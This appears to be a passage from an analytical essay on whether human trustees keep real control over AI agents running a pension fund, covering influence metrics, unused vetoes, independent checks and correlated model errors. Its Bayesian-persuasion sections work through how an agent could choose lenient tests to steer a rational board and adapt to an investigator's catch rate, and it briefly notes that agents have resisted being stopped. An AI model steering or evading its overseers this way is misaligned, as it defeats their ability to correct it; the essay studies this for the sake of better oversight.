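Suppose three reviewers each check an agent that says "yes" half the time. The first reverses the agent's answer at random in 3% of cases, without reading the files. The second ignores the agent's answer and tosses a coin. The third studies every file, finds that the agent is right each time, and always agrees.

The first reviewer's human share is 0.19. Anyone who knows the agent's answer can predict hers with 97% confidence, which leaves 0.19 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1. The second reviewer scores 1 because the agent's answer does not help predict a coin flip. The third reviewer scores 0, even though she is the only one doing her job.

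The scores are a defensible measure of what each reviewer added to these outcomes. The fund would have made the same decisions without the third reviewer, but very different ones without the coin. The scores are an inadequate measure of authority, however, because a reviewer who reversed only the worst 3% of recommendations could score 0.19, the same as one who reversed 3% at random. A board that wants to look independent can also easily inflate its score by rejecting a few proposals at random.

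The coin-tosser's influence is not linked to her reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven separate causal control from rational control. A person acting under a phobia causes what she does, but her behaviour does not respond to reasons she accepts. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, states that a system which tracks reasons cannot decide by random or arbitrary processes. The philosopher Philip Pettit similarly holds that control requires direction as well as influence. The coin-tosser may still be responsible for the results, since she chose to use a coin, but the results do not depend on any view she has of the proposals.

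The fund could test for this link with pairs of files. In both files the agent recommends approval, and they differ in one fact that the reviewer has said would be a decisive reason to refuse. The results might look like this:

| Reviewer | Refuses without the reason | Refuses with the reason | Difference | Human share in normal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses 3% at random | 3% | 3% | 0 | 0.19 |
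| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Judges carefully | 0% | 90% | 90 points | 0 |

The difference column ranks the reviewers correctly, but it covers only the reasons that someone thought to test. A reviewer who knows which files are tests can also review those more carefully.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, partly account for the human's reasons by adding two scores for a single past decision. The first compares the best conclusion from all the evidence with the conclusions that the human's evidence and the machine's evidence would each support alone. If both sources support the same conclusion equally strongly, the human scores 0.5, so agreeing with the machine no longer automatically earns a zero. The second rates how reasonable her action was, given what she knew. It is 1 for the best available action and falls towards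 0 for worse ones. A reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would therefore lose points whenever the toss picked a worse action. But an investigator can normally see only what a reviewer did, not how she weighed the evidence, and the first score assumes that she combined her evidence with the machine's perfectly.

### Trials that withhold the machine's advice

The human share has another weakness, because two parties can agree without either influencing the other. A randomised trial can distinguish agreement from influence by hiding the machine's advice in some cases.

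*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge decided whether to release arrested people on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. For every case, court staff calculated risk scores and a recommendation, based mainly on the person's age and criminal record. The judge received them only if the case number was even.

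In the first year, the judge gave signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without the advice and in 705 of the 948 cases with it. On these totals, the advice seems to have had almost no effect.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the decisions with the recommendations case by case, using slightly updated data. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it. When the recommendation was cash bail, showing it to the judge raised the use of cash bail from 43% to 52%. When the recommendation was a signature bond, showing it lowered the use of cash bail from 15% to 11%. The increase and decrease nearly cancelled out in the total number of cash bail decisions.

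The formula for the human share, applied to their counts, gives about 0.83 when the judge saw the recommendation and 0.91 when the judge did not. If the formula measured only influence, the second figure would be 1, because the judge can't be influenced by unseen advice. It is lower because the judge and the algorithm responded to some of the same facts. The difference of 0.08 is therefore a better guide to the influence of the advice than either figure alone. A fund whose trustees always see the agents' recommendations can calculate only the first figure. To calculate the second, it would have to hide some recommendations at random and record them.

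A short trial may still miss how people change. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour adapts over repeated use. They separate four effects on the quality of outcomes, and the same comparisons work for agreement with the agents. Suppose that trustees who have never seen a recommendation agree with the agents 60% of the time. Agreement rises to 70% when they first see recommendations and 90% after a year, then falls to 80% if the fund hides the recommendations again.

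The immediate effect is 10 points and the effect of habituation is another 20, for a global effect of 30. A one-week trial would have measured only the immediate effect. Wang and Baiocchi call the last comparison the skilling effect. After a year with the agents, the trustees agree 20 points more often than trustees who never had them, even when they see no recommendation.

In trials like the one in Dane County, the same judge sometimes had the advice and sometimes did not, so the comparison is biased if earlier advice changes how a judge handles later cases without it. Wang and Baiocchi note that a test of the bail data found no such spillover, though it may have been too weak to detect one. Their own design gives some people the advice throughout, gives others none, and starts or stops it at staggered times for the rest. Five trustees are too few for this design, so several funds would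 have to take part.

Evidence from medicine suggests that AI's influence on doctors varies greatly with the setting. In a 2026 trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could hardly tell notes by doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from notes by doctors who worked without it. This counts against wholesale copying, although the comparison could miss a few important changes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI and could reject. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

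All these studies vary the machine's advice, so they measure its influence on people. An experiment to measure the trustees' influence on the fund has to vary what the trustees do. For small, reversible decisions, the fund could let a random half of the agents' proposals take effect without review and compare the results with those of the reviewed half. If the results don't differ, the trustees' review is adding little to those decisions, although it might still stop a rare disaster.

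### When the machine is better

A serious objection to this criterion is that more human influence can make decisions worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so patients would presumably have preferred the doctors to have less influence on the diagnosis.

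The doctors might have done better with practice. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, other recent work suggests larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or when the workflow has them collaborate with the model. The machine is also not always better than the human. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the algorithm's recommendations alone would have tended to produce more errors than the judge made, with or without advice. But the weakness of current machines is a poor argument for human authority, because the argument fails once machines improve.

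A better answer separates questions of fact from questions of value. Whether a pensioner's documents are genuine is a question of fact, and the trustees' wishes don't affect it. If the agents are better at detecting forgeries, the trustees lose little by accepting the agents' estimates. How bad it is to turn away a sick pensioner, compared with paying a false claim, is a question of value. An agent's greater accuracy helps there only if it is accuracy about what the trustees, or the people they serve, care about.

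Suppose the trustees think that refusing a genuine claim is five times as bad as paying a false one. If p is the probability that a claim is false, they should pay when p is less than 5 × (1 − p), which means p is below about 83%. An agent that treated the two errors as equally bad would pay only when p is below 50%. Even with perfectly accurate probabilities, it would refuse every claim with p between 50% and 83%, against the trustees' values.

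The second rectangle experiment has the same structure. The students' scoring made missing a defective item one and a half times as bad as rejecting a good one. The machine with the lower threshold behaved as if missing a defective item were about fifty times as bad. The students were right to rely less on that machine, although it could tell the items apart much better than they could. Bail decisions involve a similar choice. Imai and colleagues found that the algorithm's recommendations might be unnecessarily severe unless a new crime or a missed court date is considered bad enough. Data on reoffending cannot determine how bad these outcomes should be considered.

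This suggests that the trustees should want a large share in the values and could accept a small one in the facts. Douer and Meyer's measure cannot show how large their share in the values is. If the trustees choose the factor of five and the agents apply it faithfully to every claim, the agents' output settles every outcome, so the human share by this measure is zero. But the trustees' choice decides every claim between 50% and 83%. The fund can measure that influence by running the agents on past claims with a factor of five, then with a factor of one, and counting the decisions that change.

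Some choices remain open after everyone has weighed the reasons. Kozlovski uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, yet it would be strange to call them exactly equal. A board choosing between two worthwhile but very different investment policies may be in the same position. Agents could pick either policy without going against any of the trustees' reasons, so they might pass a tracking test while making the choice themselves. In such cases the trustees have to choose directly, and the objection about quality does not apply because neither policy is better.

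The line between fact and value is also easy to blur. An agent that labels a claim "high risk" has already judged how much risk is too much, so the fund should instead ask for the probability that the claim is false. But an agent that wanted to refuse a claim with a 60% chance of being false could still report 85%, and the trustees' own rule would then require refusal. To catch this, the fund would have to investigate a random sample of claims and check whether about 85% of those rated 85% likely to be false were in fact false.

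## Vetoes that are never used

Suppose the fund's board, to save time, lets each of the agents' proposals take effect after 24 hours unless a trustee objects. A year later, the agents have made 52,000 proposals and no trustee has objected to any. The trustees say the agents have learned what the board will accept. A pensioner who dislikes the fund's investments thinks the board has stopped governing. Both explanations fit the fund's records.

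The trustees have exercised authority over a decision if they stopped or changed it. They have dispositional authority over it if an objection from them would have stopped or changed it, even if they never object. During that year the trustees exercised no authority through their veto. Whether they had dispositional authority depends on what would have happened if they had objected, which they never did. We can't find out by comparing what happened after approvals with what happened after refusals, because there were no refusals.

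### Silence as evidence of control

In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich described a "rule of anticipated reactions", by which people adjust their plans to what they expect a powerful person or group to accept. The influence of the powerful therefore often leaves no visible trace. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, remarked that public opinion had forced the Office to change its policy only once. Friedrich replied that officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react, and so avoided policies they would later have had to reverse.

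The fund's agents could be doing the same. If they have learned that the trustees reject tobacco companies, they will stop proposing them, and the veto will shape the fund's holdings without anyone using it. On this view, frequent vetoes are a sign of weaker control, because each one means that the agents misjudged the trustees or ignored them.

But a board with no control could leave the same record. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) addresses this problem in American government. Critics had noticed that Congress seldom held hearings on regulatory agencies and concluded that the agencies did as they pleased. Weingast and Moran answered that hearings would also be rare if Congress had the agencies firmly under control. Hearings take time and staff, so Congress could keep them as a "club behind the door" for agencies that strayed, and the better the threat worked,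 the fewer hearings Congress would need to hold.

To decide between the two theories, they checked whether an agency's behaviour changed when its overseers' preferences did. They chose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, and measured senators' preferences using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. The ratings alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC issues. Between 1964 and 1976, when members of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC had higher ratings, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a new consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protected small businesses.

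Most of the subcommittee's members left after the 1976 election. Its average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC still had many consumer cases under way, and its new chairman had written much of the consumer legislation as a Senate lawyer. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted the FTC's most controversial work. In Weingast and Moran's view, the FTC had followed its old overseers closely and had not yet adjusted to the new ones, though newspapers described it as a runaway agency that Congress had finally caught.

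Their full study, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), tests the same two theories. It is good evidence that silence can coexist with control, but it covers only one agency. Growing public concern about consumers could also have moved the senators and the FTC in the same direction without either controlling the other.

A fund can run a cleaner test with a variant of the trial that skips review for half of its small, reversible decisions. It randomly picks half of the kinds of decision and tells the agents that no trustee can object to those for three months. Someone who does not know which half is which then counts the proposals in each that go against the board's known wishes. If the rate is 4% without the veto and 1% with it, the unused veto has been preventing three such proposals in every hundred. If the rates are equal, the veto is probably not affecting the agents'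 conduct, though it might still work if a trustee used it.

### Silence that hides a loss

Some powers disappear when someone tries to use them. The philosopher C. B. Martin published an argument about such cases in 1994, and Lewis (1997) set out its consequences in *Finkish Dispositions*. Philosophers had usually held that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way when it received the stimulus. On this view, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck.

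Martin imagined a machine, the "electro-fink", that instantly cuts the current in a live wire when a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live as long as nobody touches it, but no current would flow if somebody did. Lewis called a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish when tested, and pointed out that a fast circuit-breaker is close to a real example.

Lewis's example is a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and will cast a spell to toughen it the moment anything strikes it, so the glass would not break. Lewis still counted it as fragile because it is physically identical to other, fragile glasses from the same production line. He therefore revised the definition so that, roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some property that would make it break when struck, provided it kept that property long enough.

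The two definitions differ on whether a finkish veto counts as a veto. Suppose the fund's software blocks any proposal a trustee objects to, but the company that supplies the agents can disable the objection button and would do so within minutes of its first use. The trustees have a veto by Lewis's definition, since an objection would work if the software stayed as it is, but not by the older definition.

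The older definition suits authority better than Lewis's, though he may well be right about glass. A trustee who objects to a sale needs the sale to stop. Lewis's argument also assumes that an object's dispositions don't depend on its surroundings, but a trustee's authority always depends on what other people and systems would do.

Lewis describes the reverse case, in which something lacks a disposition but would gain it when tested, like a dead wire that becomes live when touched. A board with no veto in its rules might gain one by protesting publicly, if the protest led a regulator to freeze the agents' trades.

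Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, imagined a person in the sorcerer's position. Black wants Jones to do something but would prefer to keep his own involvement hidden. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and will step in only if Jones is going to choose something else. Black can tell what Jones will choose, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one of the two choices. Jones chooses what Black wants for reasons of his own, and Black does nothing.

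Frankfurt concluded that Jones is fully responsible for his action even though he could not have avoided it. He also wrote that what Jones does "is not up to him". *Responsibility and Control* (1982), a reply to Frankfurt, accepts that responsibility need not require control. The trustees could be in Jones's position. If they let a sale through for good reasons while the supplier stood ready to override any objection, they could fairly be blamed for a sale they had no power to stop.

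The trustees could also be in Black's position. If they watch the agents closely and would step in before any unacceptable sale, they control the sales without ever acting. Control depends on who would prevail if both sides insisted. But Black knows what Jones is about to do and has a sure way of preventing it. A board may lack both advantages, as it does when its trustees only read about sales in a monthly report.

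### A queen, a grand duke and a governor-general

In 1708 Queen Anne, on her ministers' advice, refused assent to a bill to set up a militia in Scotland. No British monarch has refused a bill since. Friedrich thought that even one visible reversal suggests that whoever caused it has influence throughout. Because Anne was following advice, her refusal is weak evidence that the monarch had a real veto even in 1708. After three centuries, it also has little bearing on what would happen if a monarch refused a bill against the government's wishes.

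Luxembourg came much closer to a test. Article 34 of its constitution gave the Grand Duke a complete veto on paper. He had three months to approve a law after parliament voted for it. A law he did not approve in time lapsed, according to *Projet de révision de l'article 34 de la Constitution* (2008), an opinion by the Conseil d'Etat, which advises on the country's legislation.

In 2008, as Luxembourg's parliament was preparing to legalise euthanasia, Grand Duke Henri let it be known that he would not approve the law. On 3 December the government proposed an amendment that removed the constitutional requirement that the Grand Duke approve laws and left him only the duty of promulgating them, according to *La monarchie constitutionnelle* (2019) by Meyers, a former chairman of parliament's constitutional committee. The prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, also opposed the euthanasia law but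 thought parliament should have the last word (AgenSIR, *Luxembourg*). On 11 December parliament passed the amendment on its first vote by 56 to 0, with one abstention (JURIST, *Luxembourg parliament limits monarch's legislative role*, 2008).

Henri's veto was very nearly finkish. Lewis noted that a disposition that takes time to work can disappear before it finishes, and Henri's veto needed three months to take effect. Parliament had scheduled its second vote on euthanasia for 18 December, so the three months would have ended around 18 March. The amendment took effect on 16 March, according to WIPO Lex's *Constitution du Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2009).

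The amendment removing Henri's veto itself needed his signature, as the Conseil d'Etat pointed out, so he could formally have blocked it, but he had already said he would sign. Refusing might not have saved the power. When King Baudouin of Belgium refused to sign an abortion law in 1990, parliament declared him temporarily unable to reign and the law was enacted without his signature.

The Conseil d'Etat would probably have denied that Henri lost much. In its view, the Grand Duke's approval had long been purely formal, and the amendment brought the written constitution closer to the "lived" one. If so, the veto already had no real force before 2008, and the threat to use it only made that public. Henri's objection did not stop the euthanasia law, but it meant that nobody could take his signature as approval of the law's contents.

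Australia is the counterexample, because in 1975 its governor-general dismissed the federal government, which none had done in the 74 years since federation. Many Australians had considered the office ceremonial. The prime minister, Gough Whitlam, had a majority in the lower house but could not get his budget through the Senate. In November the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, who represented the Queen, dismissed him and appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, as caretaker prime minister. Fraser won the election a month later. The power of dismissal is still in the constitution, although nobody has used it against a federal government since.

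Kerr gave Whitlam no warning because, he later explained, Whitlam might have asked the Queen to dismiss Kerr first. Henri announced his objection in advance, which gave parliament time to act. Advance notice may therefore defeat a power that would have succeeded as a surprise. The fund's trustees would struggle to surprise the agents if the agents handled the board's messages, since the agents might learn of an objection before the other trustees did.

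### Bosses who promise not to interfere

A veto may also go unused because its holder has promised not to use it. In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), the economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argued that a boss inside a firm can never really give away the right to decide, because she can always take it back. She can only promise to let her subordinates' decisions stand, and she will keep that promise only as long as she would lose more than she gained by breaking it.

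In a simplified version of their condition, G is what the boss would gain by overruling one bad proposal. D is what she would then lose each year because her subordinates, no longer trusting her, put less effort into finding good projects. If r is the annual interest rate, she keeps her promise when

G ≤ D/r.

If D is €10,000 and r is 5%, the limit is €200,000. She would knowingly allow a proposal that cost her €150,000 but veto one that cost her €300,000. Her record could show years without a veto on small matters even though her veto was fully effective for large ones.

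This explanation justifies fewer unused vetoes if the subordinates are AI agents that work just as hard after being overruled, because D is then close to zero. A board that repeatedly lets their costly proposals pass has probably failed to notice the cost or found that it cannot refuse.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence on how people use a veto over an AI agent as they gain experience. Anthropic studied users of Claude Code, its agent for writing software, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action. Users can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent while it works.

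| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from start to stop. The approval figures compare users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions with those who had completed about 750. The experienced users gave fewer approvals but stepped in nearly twice as often, so the drop in approvals alone doesn't show that they were giving up control. Anthropic concludes that many had moved from checking each action to watching the work, and advises against rules that would require a person to approve every action. Its criterion is whether people are in a position to intervene, which amounts to choosing dispositional authority over exercised authority. Anthropic sells the agent and so benefits from lighter rules, but the figures support the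 narrower claim that fewer approvals need not mean less attention.

They support it only up to a point. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an extremely heavy user and may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interruptions can become more or less frequent under good oversight.

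Many of the interruptions were also not vetoes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped the agent because they had enough help to continue alone. The study can't measure how many harmful actions nobody interrupted. Programmers also have an advantage over trustees because they can test the agent's work by running it.

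### What makes a veto live

To be able to intervene, the trustees need notice before a proposal takes effect and the ability to object in the time that remains. The agents must comply with the objection, and so must anyone else whose cooperation it needs. The trustees also need an alternative they can tolerate, or they will not dare to object. Finally, they must still have the veto after using it. Notice, ability, compliance and a tolerable alternative determine whether a single objection works. If each is present 90% of the time when the ones before it are, the trustees will stop only about 66% of the proposals they would want to stop.

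The fund's 24-hour rule fails on notice. If trustees check the queue only on Mondays and Thursdays, and proposals arrive evenly through the week, they will see only two in seven before the proposals take effect. Trustees' ability to block a proposal depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose each trustee has a 60% chance of being free to respond on a given day. If any one of the five can block a proposal, someone will be free to do so 99% of the time, but if a block needs three of them, enough will be free only 68% of the time.

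The cost of refusing a proposal depends on what happens without it. If the agents propose a new outside manager on the day the old contract ends, a gap might cost the fund €2 million. Sensible trustees would then accept any candidate who is less than €2 million worse than the one they wanted. Refusing would cost far less if they had seen the proposal a month earlier. A larger question of the same kind is how much the fund would suffer without the agents themselves.

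Drills can test all of these conditions, some much better than others:

| Condition | Drill | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in time | Add a harmless marked proposal to the queue and record when a trustee first sees it | Whether a harmful proposal would be as easy to recognise |
| Ability to act | Ask the trustees at an unannounced hour to block a proposal, and time them | Whether they would act when unsure that they were right |
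| Compliance | Refuse a small real sale, then check for a month with the bank that holds the shares | Whether the agents would comply when more was at stake |
| Tolerable alternative | Refuse a routine service for a week and do the work by hand | Whether the fund could bear a longer interruption |
| Survival | Compare the trustees' permissions, notice periods and contracts before and after a refusal | Whether anyone would remove the veto after a refusal that hurt them |

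The check on compliance has to cover other ways the agent could reach the vetoed result, such as a share loan. This check is especially important because AI agents have resisted attempts to stop them in some experiments. An agent that recognises a drill may also behave better than usual.

Repeating a drill gives only limited assurance that a veto will work. If 20 drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, and that limit applies only to occasions that resemble the drills. A real refusal is likely to come in unusual conditions, perhaps during a market crash with two trustees away.

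Whether a veto would survive being used is the hardest condition to test in a drill, because people remove a veto when it blocks something they care about, and a good drill blocks little that matters to anyone. Luxembourg's grand dukes could have practised vetoing trivial bills for a century without learning how parliament would respond when one of them refused to approve a euthanasia bill. The fund can learn a little more by asking who could take the veto away, how quickly, and whether the trustees would have to agree. Requiring the trustees' agreement might not protect the veto, since Grand Duke Henri had to agree to the removal of his own and did.

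## Whether the humans have information the agents do not control

Even a veto that nobody can remove is of little use to trustees who can't tell which proposals to stop. The fund's trustees learn about each proposal from a file that the agents prepare, and when they refuse one, it is usually because of something in that file. The agents can therefore influence refusals as well as approvals without interfering with the vote or lying.

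People usually suggest an independent channel as the remedy, meaning a source of information that the overseen agents do not produce, filter or influence. For example, a trustee has an independent channel if she herself phones the bank that holds the fund's shares, but not if the agents fetch the bank's statement and summarise it for her. How much such a channel helps depends on its quality and on how the agents respond to it.

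### Steering a rational board

*Bayesian Persuasion*, a 2011 paper by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow, examines how far one party can steer another who is free, rational and aware of the attempt. Its example is a prosecutor and a judge, but the question applies equally well to the fund.

Suppose an agent brings the trustees 100 investment projects, of which 30 are sound. The trustees know that 30 are sound but not which ones. They think approving an unsound project is just as bad as refusing a sound one, so they approve any project that is at least 50% likely to be sound. The agent wants all 100 approved. The trustees would refuse every project if they had no report, and would approve the 30 sound ones if they had a complete report.

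The agent can do better than either by choosing in advance which tests to run. It picks tests that all 30 sound projects pass, and that 30 of the 70 unsound ones pass too. It then reports the results honestly. A project that passes is sound with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5,

so the trustees approve all 60 that pass. The agent can't get more than 60. At least half the projects the trustees approve must be sound, and only 30 sound projects exist, so at most 30 unsound ones can get through.

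The trustees know exactly what the tests are and could refuse any project. Yet they decide correctly on 70 of 100 projects, the same number they would have got right by refusing all of them unread, so the agent's report has not improved their accuracy. It has led them to approve twice as many projects as an honest report would have. The report also determines every outcome, so the human share, as Douer and Meyer define it, is zero.

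The agent's power here comes from commitment. If it could make any claim about a project without proof, it would call every project sound, and the trustees would learn nothing and approve none. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that weaker commitment never helps the persuader, so 60 is the maximum. They think commitment is realistic where a law or a public register enforces it, as with clinical trials that researchers must register before enrolling patients. An AI agent may come fairly close to commitment if the board can run the same software on past projects and see how often it passes bad ones, though less so if the supplier changes the software every week. Even without a plan to mislead anyone, an agent might come to favour lenient tests if its developers rewarded it for approvals in training.

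An agent whose wishes are closer to the trustees' may reveal less. If the trustees would approve any project with at least a 40% chance of being sound, the agent could get 75 projects through, and its tests would expose only 25 unsound ones instead of 40.

The trustees can counter this by raising their standard. If they insisted on an 80% chance, the agent could get only 37 or 38 projects through, about 30 of them sound. Kamenica and Gentzkow add that a decider who can commit to refusing whenever any doubt remains can force full disclosure, provided refusal is what the persuader likes least. Real trustees would find that commitment hard to keep, because they would want to approve a project that was 90% likely to be sound. It would also mean that an honest agent that was unsure got nothing approved.

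### Adding an independent check

Now suppose the fund hires an outside investigator who catches a fraction c of unsound projects and clears every sound one. The trustees never approve a project that she flags. Let q be the share of unsound projects that pass the agent's tests. The unsound projects that pass the tests and also get past the investigator make up 0.7q(1 − c) of the total. The trustees will approve what is left only if the unsound part is no larger than the sound part:

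0.7q(1 − c) ≤ 0.3.

An agent that knows about the investigator can relax its tests until the two sides are equal, which gives

q = 3 / (7(1 − c)).

Approvals then stay at 60% until c reaches 4/7, or about 57%. At that point q is 1, so the agent is passing all of the unsound projects and can't raise q any further. For higher c, approvals fall to 0.3 + 0.7(1 − c).

| Share caught (c) | Unsound projects the agent passes | Caught by the investigator | Unsound projects approved | All approvals |
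|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 57% (4/7) | 70 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| 80% | 70 | 56 | 14 | 44 |
| 90% | 70 | 63 | 7 | 37 |

The threshold is 4/7 because the agent's own best report exposed 40 of the 70 unsound projects. An investigator below that threshold only does work that the agent would otherwise have done. At 4/7, the trustees could also start approving projects on the investigator's word alone.

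An investigator who catches half of the unsound projects would stop 30 projects out of every 100, but the board would still approve as many bad investments as before. An agent that could predict her verdicts would get the same 60 approvals by passing only unsound projects she was going to clear, and she would catch nothing. The number of catches is therefore a poor guide to whether the check is working, and the fund should instead count the unsound projects it approved.

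The fund should also keep counting approvals. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that once the prosecutor has reported, even a little extra information would benefit the judge. It would also benefit the trustees, as long as the agent's tests stayed the same. A 50% check would at first cut approvals from 60 to 45, but they would gradually return to 60 as the agent adapted. The fund could slow this down by not telling the agent how good the investigator is, although the agent might work it out from which proposals fail.

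The derivation makes several strong assumptions. The agent and the trustees both know the 30% figure, the tests and c. The investigator never flags a sound project, and she is equally likely to catch an unsound one whether or not it passes the agent's tests. The agent cares only about approvals and faces no penalty when she catches an unsound project.

The last assumption matters most in practice. Suppose each catch harms the agent more than an approval benefits it, perhaps because the trustees suspend it for a while. With a 50% check, every unsound project the agent passes is as likely to end in a catch as in an approval, so the agent does best to pass only the sound ones. Approvals then drop to 30, even though the check is below the threshold. The risk of being caught would not deter an agent that could predict which projects would be caught.

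### When two sources make the same mistakes

A fund that can't find one good check might combine two mediocre ones. Suppose an auditor and a checking program each catch 40% of unsound projects. Neither would change approvals on its own. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and catch 64%. That is above the threshold, so approvals fall to about 55. But if the program misses 90% of what the auditor misses, the pair catches only 46%, and approvals stay at 60.

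This is what independence means statistically. A check is independent of the agents if it is no more likely to be wrong when they are wrong than it is in general:

P(check wrong | agents wrong) = P(check wrong).

A separate company with a separate contract can fail this test. Many people hope that AI models from different developers will pass it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested that hope on multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different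 companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

Random guessing is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and human students would share them too. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. But a check is meant to catch tempting mistakes, so this should not reassure the trustees much.

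*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later found the same pattern in legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote could not identify which model that was.

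A simple formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel of n judges is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. *SynthAVE* (2026) applies the formula to 21 AI judges that assessed product data for online shops. With ρ at 0.36, they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, and more judges of the same kind could not raise the total above 1/0.36, or about 2.8. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were worth 2.0 to 2.5 votes. That panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member, although the panel of 21 did outperform its own.

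The correlation in the online-shopping study was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Suppose the fund's agents make 1,000 decisions and get 100 wrong, and that a check is also wrong on 100 of the 1,000. Those correlations would then imply the following:

| Check | Chance it is wrong when the agents are | Agents' errors it misses, out of 100 |
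|---|---|---|
| Truly independent | 10% | 10 |
| AI from another family | 41% | 41 |
| AI from the same family | 58% | 58 |

### Using one AI to check another

Another AI is therefore a real check, but a much weaker one than its accuracy suggests. It may also grade the agents misleadingly. Kim and colleagues used some models to mark others' answers and found that each marker overrated less accurate models because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were mistaken.

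A model's review of its own work can be useful. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 pieces of their own code with mathematically proven security flaws, and they recognised 70 as vulnerable. The models evidently had the knowledge to identify these flaws but had not applied it when they wrote the code. A 79% catch rate would be well above the 4/7 threshold, but every piece of code in the test was flawed, so a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test also gave the models no reason to hide anything.

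Reviewers have done worse on a broader mix of mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reviews of two models matched only 56.7% of the errors planted in code and analysis, which would fall just short of the 4/7 threshold. The closeness is a coincidence, and newer models may do better, but a board should not assume that adding a model will take it past the threshold.

AI reviewers seem to be weakest where a decision depends on judgment. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared three of them with human reviewers of the instruction files that programmers write for AI agents. The AI reviewers found 5–7% of the humans' concerns about matters that anyone could verify, such as outdated facts. The best of them found 2.2% of the concerns about whether an instruction should exist at all. The missed concerns had substance, since the files' authors acted on 71% of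 those that all three AI reviewers missed, compared with 55% of those that the AI reviewers caught. The comparison takes the humans' comments as the standard, so it doesn't count problems that only the AI reviewers noticed.

One problem is that the check often reads the same material as the agent it is checking. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no outside specification can only compare code with itself, not with what anyone wanted the code to do. Similarly, two excellent models from rival companies will both accept a forged invoice if the invoice is all they have. For the fund, getting the checking model's facts from the bank or the land registry probably matters more than getting the model from another company.

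### Rival advisers

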